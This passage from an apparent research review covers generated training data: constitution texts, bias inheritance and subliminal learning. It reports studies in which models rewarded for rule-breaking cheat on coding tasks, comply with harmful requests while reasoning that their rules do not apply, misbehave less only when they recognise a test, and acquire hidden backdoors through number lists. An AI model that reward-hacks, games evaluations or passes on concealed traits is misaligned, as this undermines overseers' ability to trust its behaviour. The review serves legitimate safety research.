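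The values in the texts therefore made a difference here, though the effect of training on any generated text had partly hidden it. This does not explain OpenAI's puzzling results, because the handbook texts were not about AIs that behave badly. Texts in which AIs break the constitution would better test whether the good examples matter or only the subject does. Lowet and Kurzeja also added the adapters to models whose training was already complete, so no later training could weaken the effect.

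Values may generalise more widely if training on them starts earlier. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* inserted short, generated first-person comments into about a tenth of a model's pretraining documents. Each comment assessed the preceding text against a written constitution. The paper then compared two three-billion-parameter models trained on the same comments, one throughout pretraining and the other only near the end. On moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training data, the model trained on the comments throughout chose the risky action 19 percentage points less often. The model that saw them only near the end resisted jailbreaks at least as well.

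This seems to contradict the finding of Tice and colleagues that late documents work almost as well. The difference probably again comes from the tests, since their documents closely matched the test questions, while the dilemmas in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* had no matching texts. In a smaller experiment, with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and a fifth of the text, starting early gained only about four points on the dilemmas, so small studies may miss such effects. The advantage also depended on fine-tuning with chats that contained the same kind of first-person comment. After fine-tuning with ordinary chats, the values from pretraining hardly showed in the model's choices on the dilemmas.

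It is particularly hard to get a model to follow rules that it has only read about. Baines and colleagues invented a charter for assigning crews to trading runs. Models read documents about all seven of its rules and then trained on examples that required only five. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a version that had not read about the charter. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains were smaller when general descriptions replaced the documents that showed an AI following those two rules. In a second experiment, which used an invented version of Python, fine-tuning on some of the language's rules made models follow the remaining ones less often.

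Value texts are meant to help where developers cannot provide examples, so these results show a serious limit. The invented settings prevent interference from the models' earlier training. But real constitutions cover ideas such as honesty that appear often in the earlier data, and training on these ideas may generalise more easily than training on made-up shipping rules.

### What later training leaves behind

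The effect of value texts can fade during later, unrelated training. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained one copy of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on about 2,500 documents that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals, and another copy on a similar number of questions and answers with the same message. They then trained both on ordinary instructions and answers. The table shows both copies' scores on a 26-question test on animal welfare.

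| Ordinary examples afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents contained about 27 times as many tokens to learn from, so the first row is not a fair comparison of formats. But the lead disappeared after only 5,000 ordinary examples. In a separate experiment, training on animal documents also made the model more compassionate towards people, whom the documents never mentioned, and some of this effect remained after further fine-tuning.

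Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training explains why their effect faded while that of Tice and colleagues lasted. Their Llama model was already a finished assistant when they trained it on the documents, whereas Tice and colleagues started with models that were not yet assistants. However, Brazilek and Tidmarsh also ran an experiment that started from a base model, and ordinary fine-tuning greatly reduced compassion there too. The amount of text could be a simpler explanation, because they used about 5 million tokens and Tice and colleagues used at least 500 million.

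Mixing some of the old data into later training helps a model keep its values. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, training on 60,000 chemistry examples weakened the values of every model, although those that had seen the comments from the start still did better than the others. Adding 3,000 of the original safety examples to the chemistry data prevented most of this weakening.

The method of later training also matters. Baines and colleagues trained a Gemma 4 model on tasks in which following the charter and choosing the cheapest crew led to the same answer. When this training was fine-tuning, earlier training on texts about the charter made the model 34 percentage points more likely to follow it in later tasks where the charter and the cheapest choice conflicted. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points. Models that reasoned in writing sometimes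 quoted the charter from memory and still picked the cheapest crew.

After training on a few contrary examples, GLM-4.5-Air preferred the cheapest crew but still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. Asking a model about its values would not reveal such a change.

### Rewards for breaking the rules

Reinforcement learning can also reward a model for acting against its values, for example when a badly designed test gives full marks to code that cheats. *It's Just a Small Weapon* studies this in gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The researchers first taught the model a constitution, partly by rewarding answers that followed its rules, and then rewarded the model for breaking those rules.

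In one experiment, researchers rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. The original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 8% of such requests before this training and 82% after 60 steps. Models trained on the constitution reached 60% after 60 steps and caught up with the original by step 120. When the researchers kept rewarding adherence to the constitution on some other prompts, the rate still reached 65%. A model whose constitution had no rule against harm learned just as slowly, so the delay did not come from that rule.

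The constitution did change how the models reasoned. Before 92% of their harmful answers, they argued that their rules did not apply, for instance because a makeshift knife is "just a small weapon". The original model did this before 34% of its harmful answers. Someone monitoring the reasoning could use such arguments as a warning sign.

The other experiment rewarded cheating on coding tasks. The original model's cheating rate on one test rose from 3% to 38%, and the models trained on the constitution also learned to cheat. On another coding test, monitoring models caught a smaller share of the cheating by constitution-trained models than by the original model. Some effects of the constitution training lasted outside the rewarded behaviour. On short writing tasks that invited cheating, the constitution-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original. After the training on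 harmful requests, they also lied barely more than before, while the original model lied more.

Explaining the rules made little difference, unlike in the work of Li and colleagues, but the explanations were weak. One constitution's reason for avoiding harm was that America's lead in AI depends on trust, and another's only reason for following the rules was that the constitution assigned them. The rewards were also more extreme than a real developer would use, since every coding task in the second experiment allowed cheating.

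Value texts have also not prevented emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow kind of misbehaviour can become worse in general. Tice and colleagues reported this result for their documents, and Jose and Stastny reported it for documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable.

### Changed values or a recognised test

Even where value texts lower the rate of misbehaviour, the model may only have become better at recognising tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *m* of the situations it takes to be real and never misbehaves when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share *r* of the tests, then

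$$\text{measured misbehaviour}=(1-r)\,m$$

If *m* is 50%, raising *r* from 20% to 80% lowers the measured rate from 40% to 10%, even though the model's behaviour outside tests would not change.

Value texts could plausibly raise *r*. Many of the documents about good and bad AIs resemble reports on safety research, and one example that OpenAI printed describes a controlled study of an AI that keeps quiet about a security flaw. A model that has read thousands of these may find a blackmail scenario familiar. This would explain why both kinds of text improved some chat scores. OpenAI's researchers mention the possibility but did not measure it. Their documents produced large gains on two artificial tests but not on a test based on real ChatGPT conversations, which fits the explanation. However, several other artificial tests showed no large gain either.

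Models' recognition that they are being tested has affected results before. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) summarises two cases. In work by Apollo Research and OpenAI, models often mentioned in their reasoning that they were being tested, and they misbehaved more when researchers removed this awareness. An Anthropic model that almost never misbehaved in tests also misbehaved more often after researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to recognising tests.

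A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so reading the model's reasoning is not a sufficient check. To study this, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) expanded 11 key facts into 33,000 ideas for documents, then trained a Qwen model on the generated documents, using much the same method that developers use for value texts.

More realistic tests reduce the problem, and Google DeepMind used automatic realism checks for its auditor conversations. Suppressing recognition would give a more direct answer. If suppression worked perfectly, *r* would be zero and the measured rate would equal *m*. Comparing models trained with and without value texts would then show whether the texts had changed their behaviour.

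## How a generator's visible biases pass into the trained model

A model trained on generated text can pick up the generator's social biases. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this bias inheritance in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*. If a generator usually makes engineers men and nurses women, training on its output strengthens the stereotypes that counterfactual data augmentation tries to weaken. In principle, anyone can find such a bias by reading or counting the examples, whereas some other traits pass between models without a visible trace in the data.

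### Copying, amplification and model collapse

A trained model may copy a bias at its original strength or end up with a stronger one. Suppose 70% of the engineers in a set of real biographies are men. A generator that samples in proportion to what it learned will make about 70% of its engineers men, and a model trained on its output will copy that figure. But a generator that always chooses the most likely option will make every engineer a man, and a model trained on its output will learn that all engineers are men.

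Most generators fall between these extremes. Developers control this with a setting called temperature, *T*. If the generator has learned a share *p* for one of two options, it produces that option with probability

$$p'=\frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T}+(1-p)^{1/T}}$$

The table shows the share of men among generated engineers if every model fits its training data perfectly and then generates the data for the next one. At *T* = 1 the share stays the same. At *T* = 0.5 each round squares the odds, so odds of 7 to 3 become 49 to 9 after one round.

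| How the generator chooses | Real data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion (*T* = 1) | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Favours likely options (*T* = 0.5) | 70% | 84.5% | 96.7% | 99.9% |
| Always the likeliest | 70% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

*Data Feedback Loops* analyses models whose outputs later become training data. It similarly concludes that how much a bias grows depends closely on whether the outputs behave like samples from the training distribution.

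Classifiers usually output the most likely label, so they can amplify a bias even without a low temperature. If 70% of loan applicants with the same features repaid, a classifier labels all of them as repaying, and a later model trained on those labels has no examples of default in that group. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) study what happens when the outputs of earlier models pollute the training sets of later ones. According to *Can AI Retrain Itself Into a Bias Loop?*, they found that classifiers trained on generated data favoured one label more and more over successive generations.

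*Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a different problem, model collapse, in which models repeatedly trained on model output drift away from the real distribution and can lose its rare cases. This can happen even if the generator produces each case in proportion to its real frequency. A case that makes up one in 1,000 examples has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of being absent from a random sample of 1,000. If it is absent, a model trained on that sample has no example of the case to learn from, and neither do later models trained on that model's output.

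Collapse makes a model worse in general, while a growing bias can leave average performance intact or even improve performance for some groups. The two can occur together, since the rare cases that disappear during collapse may be the members of a small group.

### Biased biographies in the training mix

Li and colleagues measured bias inheritance by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on mixtures of real data and text that the same model had generated. Generated text made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the mixture. For gender bias, they used 3,600 short biographies of people in six professions, with the real ones split evenly between men and women.

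Six kinds of prompt were designed to bias the generated biographies. Three were about one person, and the other three had the model compare two people and write about the "outstanding" one.

| | One attribute stated | Several attributes stated | Attributes implied by a name |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | A female professor | A 40-year-old man influenced by Portuguese culture | A person called João |
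| Two people compared | A man and a woman who work at the same university | The same, with ages and cultures | Two names |

A seventh, neutral prompt gave only the profession.

When the fine-tuned models identified people's professions from biographies, accuracy rose for men and fell for women with every kind of prompt and every share of generated data. Prompts that compared two people lowered accuracy for women more than prompts that described one person. The salaries the models recommended rose for both sexes, but in most cases they rose more for men.

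Counting the men and women in the generated data would not have predicted this result. Given the neutral prompt, Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men in five of the six professions, including professor and software engineer. Li and colleagues suspect that the model learned the bias from its pretraining data, where men are more common, and that fine-tuning on generated text reinforces it. All the prompts moved accuracy in the same direction, so some of the effect may come from training on any generated biographies rather than from the particular bias in each prompt.

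In a second set of experiments, the model answered survey questions in the role of someone from an Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese or Spanish culture, and the researchers mixed these answers with those of real people. When generated answers made up 10% or 20% of the data, the fine-tuned models generally got better at tasks only indirectly related to bias, such as detecting spam or offensive language. On the Spanish tests, the improvement was still present at 50%. But even small shares of generated answers made the models worse at tasks directly about bias, such as recognising misogyny or homophobia, and larger shares made them worse still. The additional data may have helped the models with each culture's language while making them less sensitive to the stereotypes they had just learned.

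Because the researchers asked for biased data, the size of these effects doesn't show how much bias an ordinary generated dataset would pass on. The neutral prompt, which is closest to normal practice, caused the largest disparities in a hiring test where the model picked one of eight names representing the four cultures and both sexes. The study also trained each model only on its own output, so it doesn't show how well biases pass from one model to another.

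The direction of the change depends on the model. In a larger test with GPT-4o-mini, the researchers replaced half of 89,600 real biographies with generated ones. Recommended salaries then fell for men and rose for women, and the model chose men for jobs less often. A small DeepSeek model also shifted in women's favour, while four Qwen models behaved like Llama. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini's earlier fairness training had made it favour women and that its own output then strengthened this tendency. Larger Qwen models generally had a wider salary gap than smaller ones.

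### Fairness collapse over repeated rounds

The effects grew when Li and colleagues repeated the process with Llama. Each round used 3,600 real biographies and an equal amount of output from the neutral prompt. Over several rounds, recommended salaries kept rising for men and began to fall for women. Accuracy at identifying professions eventually fell for men too.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, argue that bias can grow before the usual signs of model collapse appear. They first trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on 27,752 real biographies, split equally among 28 professions. Then, for five rounds, they had the model generate biographies and trained it on them. In one setting, the model continued the first 30 tokens of real biographies, so it wrote about half of the text. In the other, it was given three real examples and wrote whole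 biographies.

To measure bias, the researchers gave the model real biographies and two professions to choose from, such as attorney and paralegal. They calculated the equal-opportunity gap between men and women for each profession and combined the 28 gaps into one score:

$$\text{gap}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{28}\sum_{c=1}^{28}\big(\mathrm{TPR}_{c,\text{men}}-\mathrm{TPR}_{c,\text{women}}\big)^2}$$

The table shows the true positive rate (TPR) in percentage points and the model's accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test. The control model trained repeatedly on the real biographies.

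| Further rounds | Gap: real text | Gap: continued openings | Gap: whole biographies | MMLU: real text | MMLU: continued openings | MMLU: whole biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 42.1% | 42.1% | 42.1% |
| 1 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 40.3% | 42.0% | 40.6% |
| 2 | 11.3 | 15.4 | 18.8 | 38.2% | 39.5% | 38.8% |
| 3 | 12.4 | 15.9 | 15.6 | 36.3% | 35.5% | 29.2% |
| 4 | 12.6 | 20.4 | 13.9 | 34.6% | 33.8% | 26.9% |
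| 5 | – | 19.4 | 13.5 | – | 32.1% | 24.6% |

When the model continued real openings, the gap rose from 13.2 to 20.4 by the fourth round. Perplexity improved from 16.1 to 11.5 over the same rounds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text of *N* tokens:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 16 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 16 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. But the researchers measured perplexity on each round's own training text. Generated text is often easier to predict than human writing, so perplexity can fall even if the model has not improved. It also fell for the control model, to 12.0, as that model trained repeatedly on the same biographies.

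General knowledge fell by about eight points in four rounds. The control model lost almost as much, so most of this loss probably comes from repeated training on a narrow set of biographies, regardless of who wrote them. But the control model's gap never rose above its starting value. This comparison is the study's best evidence that generated text caused the increase in bias.

The claim that bias grows first holds better for the early rounds than for the peak. After one round of continued openings, the gap rose by 2.7 points while the MMLU score hardly changed. Bias grew with much less damage to the model's general ability in another version of the experiment, where only the generator carried over from round to round and each new model started from the same point. After five rounds of that version, the gap was 17.9 with continued openings and 18.9 with whole biographies, while MMLU accuracy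 was still 39.1% and 37.3%.

The peak of 20.4 is partly due to a few professions. Squaring gives large differences extra weight, and in the fourth round interior designers, attorneys and physicians accounted for more than half of the sum. The difference for physicians jumped from 5 points to 44 in that round and fell back to 12 in the next, which looks like noise. The changes for some other professions were steadier and followed stereotypes. Over the five rounds, men's advantage among attorneys grew from 21 points to 49, and women's advantage among nurses grew from 9 points to 43.

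With whole biographies, the gap rose to 18.8 and then returned almost to its starting value, but the model had not recovered. By the last round, it scored 24.6% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and its accuracy at choosing between two professions had fallen from 80% to 72%. The gap may have narrowed because the model had become worse for everyone, as happened in Ma and colleagues' simulations when positive examples from one group became very rare.

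Other measures of bias gave mixed results. On CrowS-Pairs, the share of stereotypical sentences that the model preferred rose from 57.8% to 61.3% after one round of continued openings but ended at 55.6%. Proskurina and colleagues list as a limitation that larger models may react differently.

### Bias from the examples in a prompt

A generator can also pick up a bias from a few examples in its prompt. A hospital with only 80 patient records might show them to a language model and ask for thousands of similar ones. Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, studied how skewed examples affect the generated table. They describe the result roughly as a mixture:

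$$D_{\text{generated}}\approx(1-\alpha_k)\,D_{\text{model}}+\alpha_k\,\Phi(D_{\text{prompt}})$$

*D*_model is what the model would generate without examples, Φ is how the model turns the prompt's examples into new rows, and α_k is the influence of a prompt with *k* examples. Suppose 20% of the people the model generates without examples would be Black, 60% of the people in the prompt's examples are Black, and Φ keeps the prompt's proportions unchanged. With α_k = 0.5, 40% of the generated people would be Black.

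In all four models tested, a group's share of the generated data rose roughly in a straight line with its share in the prompt, and the line was steeper when the prompt contained more examples. Adding examples therefore makes the generator copy their biases more closely, though it also usually makes the generated data more realistic.

The models also copied links between attributes. When the researchers increased the share of high earners among the women in the prompt, the share rose among the generated women but stayed near 50% among the generated men. When they raised the share for Black women and white men and lowered it for white women and Black men, the generated data changed in the same way. Someone who compared only men with women, or only Black people with white people, could easily overlook this pattern because the changes partly cancel out.

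Such skews can arise by accident, but someone who supplies some of the prompt examples could also plant them. Recasens and colleagues tried this with COMPAS, a dataset of American criminal records, by training a classifier on data generated by Mistral-7B and testing it on real records. In its predictions of who would reoffend, the gap between African-American people and everyone else grew from 0.05 to 0.27 when 30% of the prompt examples were biased, and to 0.35 at 60%. A classifier trained on real records had a gap of 0.13. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy that here gives equal weight to both outcomes, changed little, from 0.52 to 0.49 and then 0.55, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the bias.

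The bias carried over to the classifier less clearly with American census data generated by another model, Mixtral-8x7B. The gap in the generated data kept growing, but the corresponding gap in the classifier's predictions of high income rose from 0.16 to 0.20 and then fell to 0.14.

### Keeping real data in the mix

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that collapse is inevitable if models train only on generated data, and that adding generated data to the real data in each round, instead of replacing the real data, reduces the problem. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) lists proofs that mixing real and generated data helps for many kinds of model.

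The example of the engineers shows why the amount matters. Take the generator that always chooses the likeliest option, and let real data make up a share *r* of each round's training set. The share of men among the engineers in that set is then

$$0.7\,r+1\times(1-r)$$

With half real data, the share settles at 85% instead of 100%, and with 10% real data, it settles at 97%. If a developer keeps all the earlier data and adds an equally large generated set in each round, the share is 85% after one round and 97% after nine. Real data therefore limits or slows the growth of a bias but does not remove its cause.

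This agrees with research on model collapse. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) notes that small, fixed shares of real data are not enough to prevent collapse and argues that developers need more human data than earlier work implied. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) shows that accumulating data alone cannot improve models from one round to the next.

There is less evidence on social bias, and it is not encouraging. In Li and colleagues' experiment, half of the data in every round was real and balanced by gender, but the salary gap still widened. In Proskurina and colleagues' first setting, about half of each biography was human writing. Neither study varied the share of real data over several rounds, so it is unclear how much real data would be enough.

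### Balancing and filtering

Recasens and colleagues tried several ways of correcting a prompt in which 30% of the examples were biased. The table shows the gap in a classifier's predictions on COMPAS for data from three generators.

| Correction | Granite-8B | Mixtral-8x7B | Qwen-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Keep a random subset | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Keep equal numbers from each group | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
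| Remove examples until both groups have nearly the same share of reoffenders | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Remove the examples most closely tied to the protected group | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Instruct the generator to balance the outcomes | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

Equalising the outcomes in the prompt worked better than equalising group sizes. For two of the generators, it brought the gap back to about the level of a classifier trained on real records. But for Granite, keeping a random subset of the same size had much of the same effect, so part of the benefit may come from using fewer examples, which weakens the prompt's influence on the generator.

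The instruction worked best with Qwen, but the classifier's F1 score fell from 0.56 to 0.39, so the data were much less useful. Reducing one gap can also widen another. On the census data, equalising outcomes in Qwen's prompt cut the gap in positive predictions from 0.12 to 0.01 but raised the equal-opportunity gap from 0.09 to 0.36.

Filtering can also remove good data. At a higher level of planted bias, an outlier detector removed 77% to 100% of the biased examples in four datasets, but also 44% to 53% of the others. On the census data, the remaining examples were more skewed than before filtering. The detector also had to be trained on real records, which a developer with only 80 examples would not have. Even with a balanced prompt, the generator may represent a small group badly, as with the generated faces and medical scans. *From Collapse to Improvement* notes that nobody has yet thoroughly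 evaluated filtering as a remedy for collapse.

### Labels, masks and an extra loss

Li and colleagues tested three remedies that leave the generated examples in the training set.

- **Token method.** A sentence before each generated text warns that it may contain bias.
- **Mask method.** A placeholder replaces names and cultural labels, and neutral words such as "they" replace "he" and "she".
- **Loss method.** An extra term in the training loss penalises the distance between the average internal representations of real and generated texts.

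With φ as the model's representation of a text, the extra term is

$$L_{\text{align}}=\big\|\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[\phi]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}[\phi]\big\|^2$$

It can be zero even if the two sets differ in other ways, because it compares only their averages.

All three methods recovered some of the accuracy on women's biographies that the model had lost by training on generated data. The warning worked best there overall, but when a small share of the data was generated text comparing a man and a woman, it could draw attention to the contrast and make the bias worse. The extra loss did best on hiring and salaries, but when half of the data was generated, it did not fully undo the damage from some kinds of prompt. Masking was the weakest on gender, probably because a biography contains many other clues to a person's gender, though it helped on some cultural tasks when only 5% of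 the data was generated. None of the methods worked well when the generated survey answers simply stated a culture. For GPT-4o-mini, where the generated data had put men at a disadvantage, masking raised men's salaries and hiring rates but left a gap between the sexes.

Each method's average effect was statistically significant, but only modestly, with *p*-values between 0.02 and 0.05. The results varied so much with the task, the kind of bias and the share of generated data that a developer would have to test each method on the intended use.

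Most remedies also require knowledge that a developer may lack. To balance or label generated examples, the developer must know which examples are generated. *SynthSentry* (2026) observes that methods against collapse assume control over the training loop, knowledge of the generator or access to labels. A company that collects text from the web may have none of these. *Position* (2026) adds that bias from pretraining can persist through fine-tuning, so later corrections may not fully remove it. The paper leaves open whether generated data mainly makes bias harder to detect or compounds it.

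## Traits that pass through data without visible traces

Unlike bias inheritance, subliminal learning passes on a trait through data that have no visible connection to it. For example, a model told to love cats writes lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers begins to name cats as its favourite animal. Researchers call the first model the teacher and the second the student.

Someone who checks every generated attack, biography or story may therefore miss a trait that the generator passes on. The risk is greatest when the generator and the model trained on its data come from the same base model. This is common. Kutasov and colleagues, for instance, had Claude Sonnet 4 write the value texts they then trained it on.

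### From cats to numbers and back

Cloud and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure and repeat it with open models:

1. Tell the teacher in its system prompt that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
2. Ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. Discard every reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers, until there are 10,000 good ones.
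4. Fine-tune a copy of the original model on these replies, without the prompt about cats.
5. Ask the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each, and count the answers that mention cats.

Some students answer with lines like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" In the original work, the effect was strong and consistent for OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. It was less consistent for Qwen2.5-7B, appearing for only a few animals.

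### Why a shared starting point matters

The 2025 work also proves a theorem that if teacher and student start from the same parameters, one small enough training step on anything the teacher writes moves the student towards the teacher. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises this result.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose the teacher's parameters differ from the shared starting point by a small change Δ, and let the matrix *J* describe how a model's outputs respond to small changes in its parameters. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *J*Δ. A gradient step of size η that reduces the squared difference changes the student's parameters by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The part of this change that points along Δ is proportional to

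$$\Delta^{\top}\big(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\big)=\eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2\ \ge\ 0$$

The result cannot be negative for any input, so even number lists move the student in the teacher's direction. A student with a different base model has a different *J*, and the guarantee no longer holds. The theorem covers only a single small step, and it doesn't show that a love of cats is the part of Δ that the student picks up.

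### Where the signal sits

One explanation is that some tokens are entangled. A language model scores each possible next token by comparing its internal state with a list of numbers for that token. There are far more tokens than numbers in the state, so the lists overlap, and raising the score of one token also raises the scores of some unrelated ones. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zur and colleagues found that making "owl" more likely also made "087" more likely, and that putting "087" in a prompt could make a model favour owls. This shows that the tokens are linked, but not that such links explain how models pick up traits from training data made up of numbers.

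Schrodi and colleagues looked at the training data instead. Teachers with different traits would write the same token at all but a few positions in a number list. Masking the tokens at those few positions, so that the student did not learn from them, removed most of the effect according to Amjith and colleagues, and all of it according to Nief and colleagues. This evidence is stronger because it comes from an intervention, but it doesn't explain how a few unusual digits lead to a preference for owls.

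Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, try to connect the digits with the behaviour. They measure how much more likely a reply *r* to a prompt *p* is when the model has been given the trait than when it has a neutral system prompt:

$$G(p,r)=\log P(r\mid \text{trait},p)-\log P(r\mid \text{neutral},p)$$

The average of *G* over text written by a teacher with the trait is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so it is positive whenever the trait changes the teacher's output at all.

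The gap can be invisible in any one example and still add up. Suppose the trait makes a teacher write the digit 7 in 12% of positions instead of 10% and leaves the proportions of the other digits unchanged. The average gap is then only

$$0.12\,\log\frac{0.12}{0.10}+0.88\,\log\frac{0.88}{0.90}\approx 0.002$$

per digit. If every digit is drawn independently, only about half of the teacher's 30-digit lists would be more likely with the trait than without it, so reading single lists would reveal nothing. But over 10,000 lists the gaps add up to about 630, with a standard deviation of about 36. The dataset as a whole clearly favours the trait.

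Liu and colleagues argue that the student's parameters drift along a "trait direction" as these small gaps accumulate. The gap of a single example hardly predicted the effect of training on it, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.27. They then sorted the examples into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each group. After 200 steps, a group's average gap correlated with its student's drift at between 0.77 and 0.85. Group averages usually correlate more strongly than single examples because the noise cancels, so the comparison exaggerates the role of accumulation, but it still shows that examples with larger gaps push the student further.

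### The case for an artefact

Nief and colleagues argue that the effect depends on how researchers happen to fine-tune. Most experiments on open models use LoRA, which freezes each large weight matrix *W*₀ and trains a small addition to it:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank *r* limits how complex the addition can be, and α sets its strength. For a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix, full fine-tuning trains 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 trains 64,000.

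In the experiments, the effect first grew and then shrank as the rank increased. Cat preferences passed best at rank 8, and eagle, owl and wolf preferences at rank 64. Dolphin preferences did not pass at any rank. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning.

The effect also depended on the system prompt. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves after training on number lists from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The default "Qwen" prompt identifies the model as Qwen, and the "ChatGPT" prompt identifies it as ChatGPT. Before training, the rate was 8.9%.

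| Prompt in training | Prompt in the test | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 20.8% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
| Qwen | ChatGPT | 18.8% | 19.9% | 15.5% |
| Qwen | None | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.7% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 97.9% | 95.7% | 17.9% |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

The student seems to tie the trait to words that appear in both training and testing. Most of the effect remained when the researchers switched on the LoRA addition only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt, and it nearly vanished when they switched it on everywhere except there. Without a system prompt, the markers between chat turns played the same role.

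Nief and colleagues suggest that a student can fit the numbers either by learning the digit patterns directly or by adopting the trait that produced them. The rank may influence which of these it does.

Later results weaken the claim about full fine-tuning. Amjith and colleagues trained students at LoRA ranks 8, 64 and 256 and measured how much more probable the trait became as an answer. The typical increase was about 48-fold at rank 8 and still about 31-fold at rank 256. They also fully fine-tuned two students on numbers from a teacher with a preference for cats. When these students interpreted the prompts for an image generator, the share of cat pictures rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 9.9 for LoRA students. This shows that LoRA is not always necessary, although the test covered only two students and one animal. Amjith and colleagues note that Blank and colleagues, like Nief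 and colleagues, found no effect with full fine-tuning.

The fragility is better established, but it is only limited reassurance for developers, because LoRA and default system prompts are both common. It also does not explain the strong results with OpenAI's models, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

### Skills, backdoors and cheating

Preferences for animals are simple traits that a short prompt can also produce. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested more complicated traits. All the successful students had the same base model as the teacher and were trained with LoRA, so these results do not answer the objection about full fine-tuning.

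| What the teacher could do | What it wrote | Student after training | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count letters in a text | Answers to unrelated instructions | 59.8% correct | 27.3% before training |
| Predict the outputs of a small random neural network | Word lists and unrelated answers | 38% of variation explained | 27% for a simple linear formula |
| Answer in French if the prompt contains a woman's name | Number lists | French for 23.5% of women's names | 0% for men's names |
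| Cheat in a chess program | Number lists | Cheated in 58.3% of games | 10.9% before training |

The random network is the clearest case of a new skill, because it could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. The transfer was partial, since the teacher explained 92% of the variation and the student explained less. The student also needed more information than the text contains. In the last three rows of the table, it was trained on the probabilities that the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next tokens. A student trained only on the teacher's text learned the right answer format for the network task but explained none of the variation.

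The letter-counting student did learn from text alone. One student also learned the French habit this way, but it needed 4.5 million number lists instead of 90,000, and it answered in French for at most 17% of women's names. Developers who train on ordinary generated text are therefore less exposed to hidden traits than those who train on a teacher's full probabilities, a standard way to make a smaller copy of a large model.

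Blank and colleagues propose that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal state. Dubiński and colleagues tested this idea by training such a vector directly on the network task. The vector matched the student on familiar inputs, but on inputs halfway between the training values it explained 11% of the variation, while the student explained 29%. A single vector may be enough for a favourite animal, but it misses part of what students learned in the network task.

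The French habit is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a trigger. It also means the model treats people differently by gender, though it learned the habit from data without names, people or French. Harmless-looking text might carry a more damaging bias in the same way. Egan and colleagues give the example of a model that passes a political bias to its successors through the code or mathematics it writes. Balancing men and women in the training data would not help, because the data need not mention either.

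### Images and a judge's scores

Amjith and colleagues found that traits a model learns from numbers can affect how it represents pictures. They used LoRA and a shared base model to train a text-and-image model on 100,000 number lists per teacher. The training included no pictures, yet in 53 of 56 cases the model's internal representations of unrelated pictures moved towards the teacher's trait.

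The researchers then used the students as the part of an image generator that reads the prompt. Students of a teacher that favoured cats raised the share of cat pictures by 5.7 percentage points for the prompt "My favorite animal." Favoured colours and art styles hardly appeared more often.

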